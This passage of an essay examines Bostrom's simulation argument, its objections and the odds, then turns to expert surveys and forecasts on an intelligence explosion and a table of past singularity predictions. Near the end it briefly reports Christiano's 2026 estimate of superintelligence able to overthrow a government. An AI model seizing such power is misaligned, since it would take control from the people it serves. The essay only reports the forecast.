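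Bostrom therefore has to assume that a program could be conscious. Philosophers call the general idea substrate-independence, meaning that minds can exist in silicon as well as in living tissue if the right processes take place. Bostrom needs only a modest version, in which copying a brain's computational processes in fine detail, for example neuron by neuron, would produce experiences. His argument still works if a program that merely behaves like a person might feel nothing. Chalmers could leave consciousness out of his case for superintelligence, but Bostrom can't, because if simulated people felt nothing, you could tell from your own experiences that you aren't simulated. He assumes substrate-independence without arguing for it, so his argument has no force for anyone who rejects it.

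To estimate the cost of an ancestor-simulation, Bostrom adds up brains. About 100 billion people have lived, for perhaps 50 years each on average, and a year has about 30 million seconds. He allows 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second for each brain. His published total is 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. (The inputs actually multiply to between 1.5 × 10³⁴ and 1.5 × 10³⁷, but the argument has room for much larger errors than this.)

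Simulating people's surroundings would add little computation if the simulators included only what people notice. Bostrom's 2001 draft, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, estimates that a person's senses take in no more than about 10⁸ bits a second, which is trivial compared with the brain's own activity. Simulators could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, simulate distant galaxies crudely, and fill in the view through a microscope only when somebody looked. Computers are harder to fake because people can check their results, so a simulation might have to track every simulated computer down to its logic elements. If someone noticed a mistake anyway, the simulators could edit that person's memory, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again.

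Bostrom compares the computation required with the power of a computer as massive as a large planet, which by one rough estimate could perform 10⁴² operations a second. Even if each ancestor-simulation needed the most operations estimated above, such a computer could run a million of them in 15 seconds. xAI's Colossus, at a theoretical peak of about 10²⁰ operations a second, would need between 5 million and 5 billion years to run one. Present technology is therefore far too slow, but Bostrom makes no assumption about dates, and his argument works equally well if the posthuman stage is hundreds of thousands of years away.

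### The formula

Let f_P be the fraction of civilizations at our level that reach a posthuman stage. Let f_I be the fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations and able to do so, and N_I the average number that each of these runs. If an average of H people live in a civilization before its posthuman stage, each simulation of that history also contains about H people. For every H people in original histories, there are then f_P × f_I × N_I × H people in simulations. H cancels out, and the simulated fraction of all people with experiences like ours is

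f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) ÷ (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

In the simulation argument, H is the average number of people who live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman. H cancels out of the formula for the fraction of people who are simulated only if civilizations that run simulations had roughly as many people before that stage as other civilizations. However, Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) showed in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* that the conclusion survives unless the difference is astronomically large.

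Suppose that 1 per cent of civilizations reach a posthuman stage, that 1 per cent of those are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and that each interested one runs a million. Then there are 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100 simulated histories for every original one. About 99 per cent of people (100/101) would live in a simulation, even though only one civilization in 10,000 ever runs any.

With the same million simulations, the simulated fraction falls below one half only if f_P × f_I is less than one in a million, so at least one of the two fractions must be below one in a thousand. With a billion simulations per interested civilization, the product would have to be less than one in a billion. Bostrom needs the estimate of computing power because, when N_I is enormous, moderate pessimism about our prospects or moderate doubt that anyone would run simulations isn't enough to keep simulated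 people in the minority.

### From the fraction to your own chances

The formula gives the proportion of people who live in simulations. Bostrom uses what he calls the bland indifference principle to get from that proportion to the probability that you live in one. Suppose you know that a fraction x of all people with your kind of experiences live in simulations, and you have no evidence that you are more or less likely than the rest to be among them. Then your credence that you live in a simulation should be x.

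He illustrates the principle with genetics. If 30 per cent of people carried a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects, and you had never taken a genetic test, you should be 30 per cent confident that you carry it. The principle is bland because it assumes little. Unlike the Doomsday argument, it applies only to people who can't tell which group they belong to.

Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, considers the objection that we may live early, before anyone has built the simulations. He accepts that this is possible and asks how likely it is. People inside a simulation also see a world in which nobody has built one yet. If everyone who sees such a world guessed that they lived early, then in the worked example 100 out of every 101 would be wrong.

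Bostrom assumes that science is broadly right about the world, including what computers could one day do, and argues that this gives us a reason to take seriously the idea that we live in a simulation. Older thought experiments, such as Descartes's demon who deceived him about everything or the mad scientist who feeds false signals to a brain in a vat, show at most that we can't rule deception out. We can still think it wildly improbable.

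### The three alternatives and a singularity

| At least one of these is true | How it could come about | What it means for a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no civilization at our level reaches a posthuman stage | Early extinction, permanent collapse, or long stagnation before extinction | It probably never happens, or it ends in disaster or levels off before the posthuman stage |
| Almost no posthuman civilization runs many ancestor-simulations | Effective bans, or a near-universal loss of interest | It could happen in almost every civilization, including ours |
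| Almost everyone with our kind of experiences lives in a simulation | Many civilizations become posthuman, and enough of them run simulations | Our simulators may have had one. Ours could still happen inside the simulation |

In the formula, the first row covers any history that never reaches the posthuman stage, even one that plateaus for a million years. Bostrom's abstract describes it more narrowly, as the human species going extinct before it becomes posthuman. In the draft, he includes a humanity that stays at or somewhat above today's technology for a very long time before it dies out, and a collapse after which primitive societies might remain on Earth indefinitely. He thought the most natural reading was that some powerful technology would kill us, such as self-replicating microscopic robots that feed on organic matter.

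Conversely, the first row would be false of us if humanity became posthuman gradually, without a singularity. Bostrom's alternatives classify civilizations by how far they eventually get and don't address the speed of progress, which a singularity depends on.

A superintelligence that killed its makers is hard to place in the table. Humanity would have gone extinct before becoming posthuman, which fits the wording of the abstract. But the machines might go on to develop every technology physics allows, and the formula doesn't require the simulators to be human. If the machines wanted to know how they came to exist, they might have more reason than we do to simulate the early twenty-first century.

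The second row leaves the most room for a singularity, but it requires near-unanimous disinterest in running simulations among civilizations that have never met. If half of all civilizations became posthuman and each interested one ran a million simulations, simulated people would stay in the minority only if fewer than one in 500,000 posthuman civilizations were interested. There are many possible motives for running simulations. Bostrom (2005), in *Why Make a Matrix?*, suggests that historians might want to explore alternative histories. In his example, Napoleon may have conquered Europe in the simulators' own history, and they made our world to find out what would have happened if he had lost. Artists might also make worlds as we make films, and a tourist industry might sell holidays in past ages.

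Two kinds of change could remove all these motives or stop people acting on them. Posthumans might decide that creating people who suffer is wrong. A few dissenters with large computers could still run a great many simulations, so nearly every civilization would also have to enforce a ban. Or posthumans might lose interest, because they already know everything such simulations could teach them and can get pleasure more efficiently by stimulating the brain directly. Either way, Bostrom concludes, their societies would not contain fairly wealthy individuals with human-like desires who were free to act on them. A single superintelligence that controlled a whole civilization could make this true of that civilization, but nearly all such superintelligences would have to make the same choice.

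If the third row is true, some civilization has already become posthuman, so the technology is possible somewhere. This is weaker evidence about our own future than it seems, because the simulators' universe might have different physics from the one we observe, and they might stop our simulation before we become posthuman.

### What follows about our descendants

Bostrom concludes that, if we are not simulated ourselves, our descendants will almost certainly never run ancestor-simulations. In the abstract of the 2001 draft, he called the contrary view, that there is a significant chance we will become posthumans who run such simulations, a "transhumanist dogma". The version published in 2003 softened "dogma" to "belief" without changing the claim. Many transhumanists expected posthuman abilities within a century and assumed that they were not living in a simulation.

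A calculation shows where the conditional comes from. Suppose you give equal odds to two pictures of the universe. In the crowded picture, half of all civilizations become posthuman, half of those want to run simulations, and each of these runs a million, so there are 250,000 simulated histories for every original one. In the empty picture, nobody runs any. You then learn that you are not in a simulation, which was certain in the empty picture but had only a 1 in 250,001 chance in the crowded one. The odds therefore move from even to about 250,000 to 1 in favour of the empty picture, in which your descendants run no simulations either.

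Under the self-indication assumption, by contrast, your existence alone favours the view that there are many simulated people by 250,001 to 1, and learning that you aren't simulated only brings the odds back to even. But before learning that, you should have been almost sure that you were in a simulation. Under either rule, it is unreasonable to be confident both that we live in an original history and that civilizations like ours commonly run huge numbers of simulations.

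The word "never" in the conditional is slightly too strong. If half of all civilizations became posthuman and each of those ran exactly one ancestor-simulation, only a third of people would be simulated. You could then reasonably believe that you were in an original history and that your descendants had an even chance of running a simulation of it. The argument depends on civilizations running many simulations. Bostrom has good reason to expect that any civilization that runs one would run many, since each would use so little of a posthuman civilization's resources, but this also assumes something about what such civilizations would want.

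None of this implies that a singularity is impossible or even unlikely. Our descendants could become superintelligent, fill the galaxy and live for millions of years in an original, unsimulated history, as long as they and nearly all civilizations like theirs didn't run ancestor-simulations. They could even run detailed simulations of history if nobody inside them was conscious. The argument rules out one combination of beliefs, and a person can avoid it by giving up the belief that our descendants will run ancestor-simulations and keeping the rest.

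### How much credence each alternative deserves

Because the argument doesn't show which alternative is true, Bostrom advised in 2003 that we divide our credence roughly evenly among the three, which would give about a one in three chance that we live in a simulation. This advice is much less well supported than the argument, because an even division depends on how we list the options. The chance would be one in five if we counted extinction, collapse and stagnation separately, and one in two if we merged everything that prevents simulations into one option.

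His later statements have varied within this range. In 2005 Bostrom thought a credence of "something like 20%" quite reasonable. In *The Simulation Argument* (2008), he replied to a critic who thought he believed we are simulated, and wrote that we probably are not. In the 2025 FAQ, he gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to name a number, partly because a number would suggest more precision than he has. He did the same that year in a podcast interview, Young and Profiting's *Nick Bostrom* (2025), where he called simulation a very serious possibility. He also observes that people who accept the argument often find it obvious which alternative is true but disagree about which one it is, and he thinks many of them are overconfident.

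Famous people might have an extra reason to suspect they live in a simulation. *Prominent people have more reason to believe we live in a simulation* (Felton, 2026) reports an interview in which Bostrom applied this idea to Elon Musk and Donald Trump. Bostrom explains in the FAQ that simulators might save computing power by simulating only a few interesting people in full and the rest as unconscious extras. A large share of all conscious lives would then belong to world-famous people, so a famous person would have less need to explain their position as a billion-to-one coincidence. Bostrom calls this sort of reasoning "murky", and it works only if partial simulations are common.

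### What would change the odds

Events could shift credence from one alternative to another. Bostrom gives the example of discovering a hazard that destroys practically every civilization that develops advanced technology. This would make it more likely that civilizations fail to become posthuman, and less likely that we are simulated. If we came close to technological maturity with no such danger in sight, the other two alternatives would become more likely. Someone who gave each alternative a probability of one third, and then ruled out failure to become posthuman, would give each of the remaining two a probability of one half. A singularity that went well would therefore be some evidence that we live in a simulation.

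Running ancestor-simulations ourselves would be much stronger evidence that we are simulated, because it would show that civilizations can get this far and still want to run them. Suppose you give equal odds to a universe in which one civilization in four runs them and a universe in which one in a billion does. If ours then began to run them, the odds would become 250 million to one in favour of the first universe, because that is how much more likely a civilization is to run them there. If each civilization that runs any simulations runs a million, almost everyone in the first universe with experiences like ours is simulated.

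Anyone simulating us could apply the same reasoning to themselves. A simulated civilization can build simulated computers and run further simulations on them, just as a program can imitate a computer that runs its own programs. Simulators at every level would therefore have grounds to suspect another level beneath them. Bostrom points out that those at the bottom would be wrong because of bad luck rather than faulty reasoning.

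The inference depends on simulated civilizations sometimes running simulations of their own, which may not happen. Every level of simulation runs on the original civilization's computers, so simulators might intervene before their creations used too much computing power. Bostrom accepts that, for this reason, most civilizations may be simulated ones that never run simulations. If each original civilization that runs simulations runs a million, and more than one in a million of those simulated histories also produces ancestor-simulations, then most civilizations that run them are themselves simulated and the inference holds. If simulators intervene often enough to keep the share below one in a million, a civilization that ran ancestor-simulations would have good evidence that it was living in an original history.

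## Objections to the simulation argument, and what remains of its conclusion

Critics have attacked every step of Bostrom's argument, from the assumption that a program could be conscious to the final step, which infers your own chance of being simulated from the proportion of observers who are. The most important part of his conclusion for our future is that, unless we live in a simulation now, our descendants will almost certainly never run ancestor-simulations. Few of the objections refute this claim, and several imply that it is true simply because nobody can run such simulations.

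### Consciousness

If no program can be conscious, the conditional is trivially true. An ancestor-simulation contains conscious people by definition, so our descendants could never run one, and you could conclude from being conscious that you weren't a program.

The philosopher Barry Dainton argued in 2002 that we might still be living simulated lives, as Bostrom notes in a survey of the debate. One way to create such lives would be to grow living brains and feed them artificial experiences. This would take more resources than running software, but a posthuman civilization could probably supply them. At 20 watts each, 100 billion brains, one for every person who has ever lived, would together use 2 terawatts, about a tenth of the power humanity uses today. The Sun gives off almost 200 trillion times as much power as those brains would need.

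### Physics

In 2025 the astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued that it is nearly impossible that we live in a simulation. Processing information takes energy, and he calculated that simulating the universe, or even a coarse version of the Earth, would take far more than simulators with our physics could supply.

Bostrom replies that simulators only have to produce convincing experiences. A dreaming brain does this on about 20 watts. Simulators could also read every simulated brain to learn where someone was about to look and prepare the view in time. If a physicist built a particle detector, the simulators could write plausible readings into its data files without simulating any particles. Even if complete simulations were possible, simulators could run far more partial ones with the same computing power, so we would probably be in a partial one.

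Another reply is that the simulators' universe may have different laws and much more powerful computers. In that case we could still be simulated, but this doesn't help the conditional, which is about what our descendants could do under the laws we observe. If even the least demanding simulations needed more computing power than those laws allow our descendants, they would never run one, and the conditional would again be trivially true. Bostrom needs the first reply to keep the conditional interesting. That reply is a good one, because Vazza's figures are for simulating matter, not what people notice.

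Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that no computer could simulate the universe, however much energy it had. They treat a complete theory of quantum gravity as a finite list of axioms from which a computer would derive space and time. By their reasoning, Gödel's theorem implies that some physical facts cannot be derived from these axioms. They also list questions that no algorithm can settle in every case, such as whether a system of many particles will reach thermal equilibrium. They conclude that nature must include something non-algorithmic, which a simulation would leave out.

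*Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that limits on what a theory can prove are not limits on what a computer can run. The Game of Life, in which squares on a grid switch on and off by a few simple rules, shows the difference. No program can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out, yet a laptop can run the patterns one step at a time. To rule out a simulation, Faizal and colleagues would have to show that nature solves an undecidable problem to get from one moment to the next, and nobody has observed such a process.

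Faizal and colleagues also rely on Lucas and Penrose's argument that human understanding goes beyond any algorithm. If that argument were right and consciousness depended on such understanding, computers could not simulate people, and the conditional would again be trivially true. If the argument is wrong, simulators can leave out the undecidable physics, as they can any other detail that nobody notices.

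### The averaging step

Bostrom and Kulczycki showed that Bostrom's formula can fail badly if some civilizations have far more people than others. Suppose 99 civilizations out of 100 become posthuman after 100 billion people have lived in each, and each of the 99 runs 1,000 simulations. The hundredth never becomes posthuman but lasts so long that 10¹⁸ people live in it. The formula gives the share of people living in simulations as 99.9 per cent, but the true share is about 1 per cent, because the hundredth civilization has about 100 times as many people as all the simulations together. All three of Bostrom's alternatives would then be false.

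Their first repair is to assume that civilizations that don't run many simulations have, on average, at most a million times as many people as those that do. This is plausible, because even a civilization with a steady population of 20 billion would have to last about 100 million years without becoming posthuman to exceed that limit.

The second repair counts one person per history. Bostrom and Kulczycki rank people by how close their birth was to the creation of the first one-megahertz processor. Each history has at most one person with rank one billion. If that is your rank, you can compare yourself only with the billionth person in every other history. The number of other people who lived in the hundredth civilization then no longer matters.

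Wehr (2017), in *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, showed that the first repair needs far more simulations than Bostrom and Kulczycki thought. In their worked example, a fraction counts as extremely small if it is below 1 per cent. So if neither of the first two alternatives holds, there can be up to 9,999 other civilizations for each one that runs many simulations. Each of the others may have a million times as many people, and simulated people must outnumber everyone else by 99 to 1. Multiplying 9,999 by a million and by 99 gives almost a trillion simulations for each civilization that runs many of them. Bostrom and Kulczycki's proof had needed about 9,900.

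By Bostrom's estimates, a planet-sized computer could run a trillion ancestor-simulations in about six months, so the repair still works. But it makes the second alternative easier to believe, since a civilization that ran a billion simulations would no longer count as running many. The conditional still holds in a weaker form: if we are not living in a simulation, our descendants will almost certainly not run trillions of them. If populations differ by at most a factor of ten, the number of simulations needed falls to about 10 million.

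### From a proportion to your own chances

In *Are You a Sim?*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson (2003) accepts more of the argument than Bostrom does. He expects humanity to survive, build the necessary computers and stay interested in simulations, so that conscious simulated people, or Sims, eventually far outnumber humans. He denies only that you should therefore think you are probably a Sim.

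In his main example, you stubbed your toe last night while drinking beer, watching baseball and thinking about the simulation argument. A "suman" is either a human who has had such an evening or a Sim who hasn't. Hardly anyone has had an evening like that, so if 90 per cent of people are Sims, about 90 per cent are also sumans. The indifference principle then seems to imply that you should be 90 per cent sure you are a Sim and about 90 per cent sure you are a suman. But because you did have that evening, you are a suman only if you are human, so the two probabilities can't add up to more than 100 per cent.

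Bostrom answered in 2005 that Weatherson had misinterpreted the principle, which doesn't apply here because your memory of the evening is evidence about whether you are a suman. Among people with such a memory, only about 10 per cent are sumans, provided that Sims have such evenings as often as humans do. Weatherson thinks we have no right to assume this. He argues that having no reason to think the memory favours one side is different from having a reason to think it favours neither. But the same doubt would apply to Bostrom's DNA example. If 30 per cent of people carry the DNA, you can't become sure that you don't carry it by cleverly defining a property involving your toe.

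Weatherson also suggests that your evidence may include more than your experiences. If you see with real eyes, part of your evidence is that you have eyes, and a Sim has none. *Simulation Expectation* (Thomas 2024) explains David Chalmers's reply that people in a rich enough simulation use the word "eyes" for whatever they see with, so they have eyes too. Thomas finds a different example harder to answer. We seem to know that the universe is over 10 billion years old and mostly lifeless, and few simulators would bother to create so much empty space. He tentatively replies that we may not know this if appearances make it likely that we are simulated.

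This is the most serious objection to the conditional. If Weatherson is right, you can reasonably believe that your descendants will run billions of simulations and that nearly everyone is a Sim, but that you are not. The DNA example makes this hard to accept. Bostrom's original paper also points out that if everyone were simulated, you could deduce that you were. It would be odd if your confidence did not rise towards certainty as the proportion rose from 98 to 99 to 99.9999 per cent.

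*Technological Uniformity Saves the Simulation* (2025) describes another objection, by Brian Eggleston. Simulations that our own descendants run cannot contain us, so we should suspect that we are simulated only if some other civilization ran simulations first. If civilizations develop in similar ways, this objection weakens the simulation argument only to a limited extent, because our descendants' simulations would then be evidence that others had run them too. But someone who thought humanity was unlike any other civilization could expect our descendants to run simulations and still believe that we are not simulated.

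### Trusting physics but not your own hands

Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, objects that Bostrom is sceptical about some evidence but not the rest. Bostrom trusts physics when he estimates how powerful posthumans' planet-sized computers could be, and we surely know at least as much about our hands as about such computers. But to use the indifference principle, he has to assume that nothing we experience, not even the sight of our hands, is evidence of whether we have physical bodies.

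If the sight of your hands does count as evidence, at least one of Bostrom's three alternatives must still be true, but you can't infer from this how likely you are to be in a simulation. Bostrom could instead rely on physics only on the assumption that we aren't in a simulation. In his FAQ, he argues that if we are in a simulation, the third alternative is true, and if we aren't, our physics is reliable and the original argument holds.

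Birch points out that being in a simulation does not make the third alternative true. The simulators might live in a universe where computing power is so scarce that they can run only a few simulations, and they might have given our world physics that allows more computing than their own. We would then be simulated, but most people would not be. He changes the DNA example to match. Someone tells you that 60 per cent of people carry the DNA, but only people without it reliably hear the true figure. You can't conclude that your own chance is at least 60 per cent, because if you carry it, the figure may be wrong.

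This objection is strong against attempts to calculate the chance that we are simulated. It is much weaker against the conditional, which assumes that we are not. On that assumption, the physics we observe is real, and we can estimate our descendants' computing power as well as we can estimate anything else about them. But the conditional still needs the indifference principle, so it fails if seeing your hands is enough to show that you aren't simulated.

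### What the odds depend on

The astronomer David Kipping tried to calculate the odds directly. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, merges Bostrom's first two alternatives into one hypothesis, that nobody ever runs ancestor-simulations, and compares it with the hypothesis that somebody does. Let p be the prior probability that somebody does, and N the number of simulated realities they produce for the one original. Then

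chance that you are in a simulation = p × N ÷ (N + 1)

Kipping sets p at one half, so the chance that we are simulated is always below 50 per cent, however large N is. Musk in effect assumes that p is 1 when he claims that the odds are a billion to one against our living in the original reality. The last column of the table, derived from the same model, gives the chance that anyone runs simulations if we are in the original reality.

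| Prior (p) | Chance you are simulated, N = 10 | Chance you are simulated, N = 1 million | Chance that simulations exist if you are not simulated, N = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 10% | 1 in 9 million |
| 50% | 45% | just under 50% | 1 in 1 million |
| 90% | 82% | just under 90% | 1 in 110,000 |
| 99% | 90% | just under 99% | 1 in 10,000 |

Once N is large, the chance that you are simulated almost equals the prior, p. Kipping's "less than 50%" therefore comes mainly from choosing even odds, which is standard when nothing favours either hypothesis. He mentions that one could set p lower because the simulation hypothesis is more complicated. Dividing credence evenly among Bostrom's three alternatives would make p one third. The conditional holds for every prior in the table.

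Thomas avoids Birch's objection by supposing that we are not simulated, which lets him trust physics. He then asks how many simulated people there would be for each unsimulated one, and proves that the odds that we are simulated are at least as high as the expected value of this ratio. In his example, if we are not simulated, there is a 90 per cent chance that no simulations exist and a 10 per cent chance that simulated people outnumber unsimulated people by 100 to 1. The expected ratio is 10, so the odds that we are simulated are at least 10 to 1.

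This follows from comparing the probabilities of three cases. The case in which simulations exist and you are outside them gets one share. The case in which no simulations exist is nine times as likely, so it gets nine. The case in which you are inside a simulation is 100 times as likely as the first, so it gets 100. That makes 100 shares for being in a simulation and 10 for not being in one.

Thomas's argument requires only a small chance of a huge number of simulations. Suppose you think that, if we live in an original history, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance both that conscious software is possible and that people run a million simulations for each original history. The expected ratio of simulations to original histories is still about 1,000 to 1.

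Thomas's result is compatible with Kipping's formula. In Thomas's 10-to-1 example, the overall probability that simulations exist is 92 per cent, and entering that as p in Kipping's formula gives the same odds. The two differ over how to interpret a forecast about posthuman civilizations. Kipping treats it as the probability that simulations exist before you ask whether you are in one, while Thomas treats it as the probability given that you aren't. The self-indication assumption favours Thomas's approach, because under it, supposing that you are unsimulated does not make simulations improbable. Without that assumption, Kipping's approach is more natural.

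Either way, the conditional still holds, and Thomas's inequality makes it more exact. If you think you are no more likely to be simulated than not, the expected ratio of simulated to non-simulated people can't be above 1. Then, supposing you live in an original history, you can't give more than a one in a million chance to a future in which simulated people outnumber the rest by a million to one.

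Thomas also disputes that running simulations ourselves would necessarily make it more likely that we are simulated. Suppose an original civilization runs 100 simulations, each simulated civilization runs 100 more, and those run none. Someone who knew this arrangement would put the odds of being simulated at 10,100 to 1. If they then discovered that their own civilization ran simulations, they would know it was one of only 101 that do, and should lower the odds to 100 to 1. The discovery raises the odds only for someone who had seriously doubted that anybody runs simulations.

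### Whether simulators would switch us off

If we do live in a simulation, whoever runs it could end it. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that simulating even one posthuman civilization might take too much computing power, in which case we should expect our simulation to end when we are about to become posthuman. The extra computing power would be needed to simulate our computers, which are harder to fake than distant galaxies. For now, simulating our brains would take far more computation than simulating our computers. By Bostrom's lowest estimate, 8 billion brains need about 8 × 10²³ operations a second, which is what 8,000 clusters like Colossus could perform. But simulating one second of a planet-sized posthuman computer would take as much computation as more than 60,000 complete ancestor-simulations.

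If we live in a simulation, a singularity could also fail to arrive because the simulators ended the simulation when it required too much computing power. This could happen without any limit, disaster or decision inside our world, even while research was speeding up. However, the risk comes from growth in hardware. An intelligence explosion in software alone, on a fixed stock of chips, would require little extra computing power from the simulators, because the chips would perform about as many operations as before. Superintelligence could therefore arrive well before the simulation required too much computing power to continue.

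The philosopher Preston Greene argued in 2020 that we could also cause our own shutdown. In Bostrom's summary, running ancestor-simulations might lead to an endless series of simulations within simulations, all of which would have to run on the original simulators' computers. Experiments that test whether we are simulated might be dangerous too. If the simulators want to know how unsimulated civilizations develop, a civilization that discovers it is simulated is no longer useful to them. Bostrom agrees that we should probably not do a decisive experiment, but doubts that one is possible, since simulators could fake the result. Philosophical arguments should be safe, because unsimulated civilizations would have them too.

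In *The simulation argument reconsidered*, Harris uses Greene's claim to argue that civilizations will avoid running simulations out of caution, which would make Bostrom's second alternative true. The conditional would then hold for a practical reason. But, as with a moral ban, nearly every civilization would have to be this cautious and restrain its dissenters. And if almost all of them abstained, hardly anyone would be simulated, so they would have little reason to be afraid.

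None of this supports a confident forecast. Peter Jenkins estimated that simulations like ours would end around 2050, when the technology to run them became widely available, and called planning beyond that date futile. His conclusion assumes that we are simulated, that our simulators will not provide the computing power for simulations within simulations, and that they would end our world to prevent them. They might instead limit how much computing we can do, or end the simulation but keep the people in it. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) argue that our simulators are more likely to be aliens than our own descendants, which would make their motives even harder to guess.

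Suppose someone gives a one in three chance that we are simulated, and even chances that simulating a posthuman civilization would take too much computing power, that the simulators would respond by shutting us down, and that they would do so before a singularity. Multiplying these gives about a 4 per cent chance that a shutdown would prevent a singularity, but nobody has evidence for any of the three even chances. Bostrom himself thinks that ordinary scientific study of our world is the best guide to how simulators would have set it up.

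## What experts and forecasters expect, and how past predictions fared

Few people can check a growth model or an anthropic argument themselves, which is a reason to ask what experts think. Most surveys of AI researchers are about when human-level AI will arrive, and that date is little evidence of whether a singularity will happen. Toby Walsh, for example, expected superhuman machines within decades but doubted that an intelligence explosion would follow. A few surveys also cover the explosion.

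### Surveys about the explosion itself

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that polls AI researchers, and several colleagues contacted researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. About 21 per cent replied. Some respondents read a short version of Good's argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that, of these, 12 per cent thought the argument quite likely to be broadly correct, 17 per cent likely, 21 per cent about even, 24 per cent unlikely and 26 per cent quite unlikely.

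Each label covered a fifth of the probability scale, so "quite likely" meant 81 to 100 per cent. Using the midpoint of each range, the average answer was about 43 per cent, but respondents were split. Half gave the argument a chance of 40 per cent or less, and almost three in ten gave it more than 60 per cent.

Researchers' views on what would happen after human-level AI have barely changed. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median answer fell between 41 and 60 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though ChatGPT appeared between the last two surveys and researchers brought forward their dates for human-level AI by 13 years.

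The argument is only that feedback *could* speed up progress, and a person can accept that without expecting it to happen, so the answers are not quite forecasts. On another question in the 2016 survey, which was closer to a forecast, the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of human-level AI, and an 80 per cent chance within 30 years.

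Müller and Bostrom (2016) found a similar pattern when they asked about superintelligence in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Their median respondent gave it a 10 per cent chance of arriving within two years of human-level AI and a 75 per cent chance within 30. Chalmers's premises allow decades for this step, so the typical respondent roughly agreed with him but thought a sudden leap unlikely.

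Researchers disagree in interviews as well as in surveys. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities, who disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion was possible and how soon one might come.

### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts has repeated its survey three times, most recently in December 2024. It published the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The last two columns of the table give the year by which the pooled forecast reaches 50%.

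| Survey taken | People analysed | Response rate | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Every occupation can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | about 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The two dates are 56 years apart in the latest survey, although they should be close together because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers who ran the survey can't fully explain the gap. Changing the question from tasks to occupations moved the date almost three times as far as eight years of AI progress did.

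Pooling the forecasts adds more uncertainty. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and an analyst has to fit a curve to each set and then combine the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* A few respondents who expect to wait centuries can shift the result a lot under one method and hardly at all under another.

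Nine in ten of the researchers contacted for the survey in 2024 didn't reply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field. But the researchers who ran the survey think it underrepresents those at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to and have seen the most capable systems. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

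Professional forecasters make mistakes with wording too. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on its expert panel because the report had presented the answers to one question as ordinary probabilities. The question had asked people to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress.

### The forecasts of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel again in April and May 2026. One question was about AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts and superforecasters both gave this about an 80 per cent chance. Assuming it comes this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

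Part of that forecast already looks slow. The experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030, and the superforecasters expected this by 2028. Both groups expected it to complete tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Naam's figure for GPT-6 Astra is about 11 hours, estimated from other tests. If that is right, AI passed the eight-hour mark within months of the poll.

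The largest revisions came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence within a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to 75 per cent. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

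After METR's report appeared, Lifland moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. thezvi reports that the group now gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Kokotajlo had seen only about a 4 per cent chance that progress would accelerate as it did.

Paul Christiano's forecasts shifted at least as much. In 2023 he gave very powerful AI a 15 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40 per cent chance by 2040 (Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*). In November 2026 he said that, if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government will exist within a year (Zvi, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026).

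These forecasters deserve credit for changing their minds when the evidence changed. But the AI Futures Project says METR's report was its biggest reason for revising its dates, and other forecasters have been revising theirs in response to the same report. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, many of the new dates are wrong for the same reason.

### Predictions that have come due

The best-known writers on the singularity gave dates, and some of those dates have passed.

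| Prediction | Writer's age at that date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1965): an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, before 2000 | 83 | Missed by at least 26 years |
| Vinge (1993): greater-than-human intelligence, not before 2005 or after 2030 | 60 to 86 | Right about 2005, with four years left |
| Yudkowsky (1996): a singularity by 2021 | 42 | Missed |
| Kurzweil (1999): a $1,000 computer with the power of a human brain by 2019 | 71 | Missed. Nvidia's H100 costs far more and falls short of the figure he used |
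| Kurzweil (2005): human-level AI around 2029 | 81 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil (2005): a singularity in 2045 | 97 | Not yet due |

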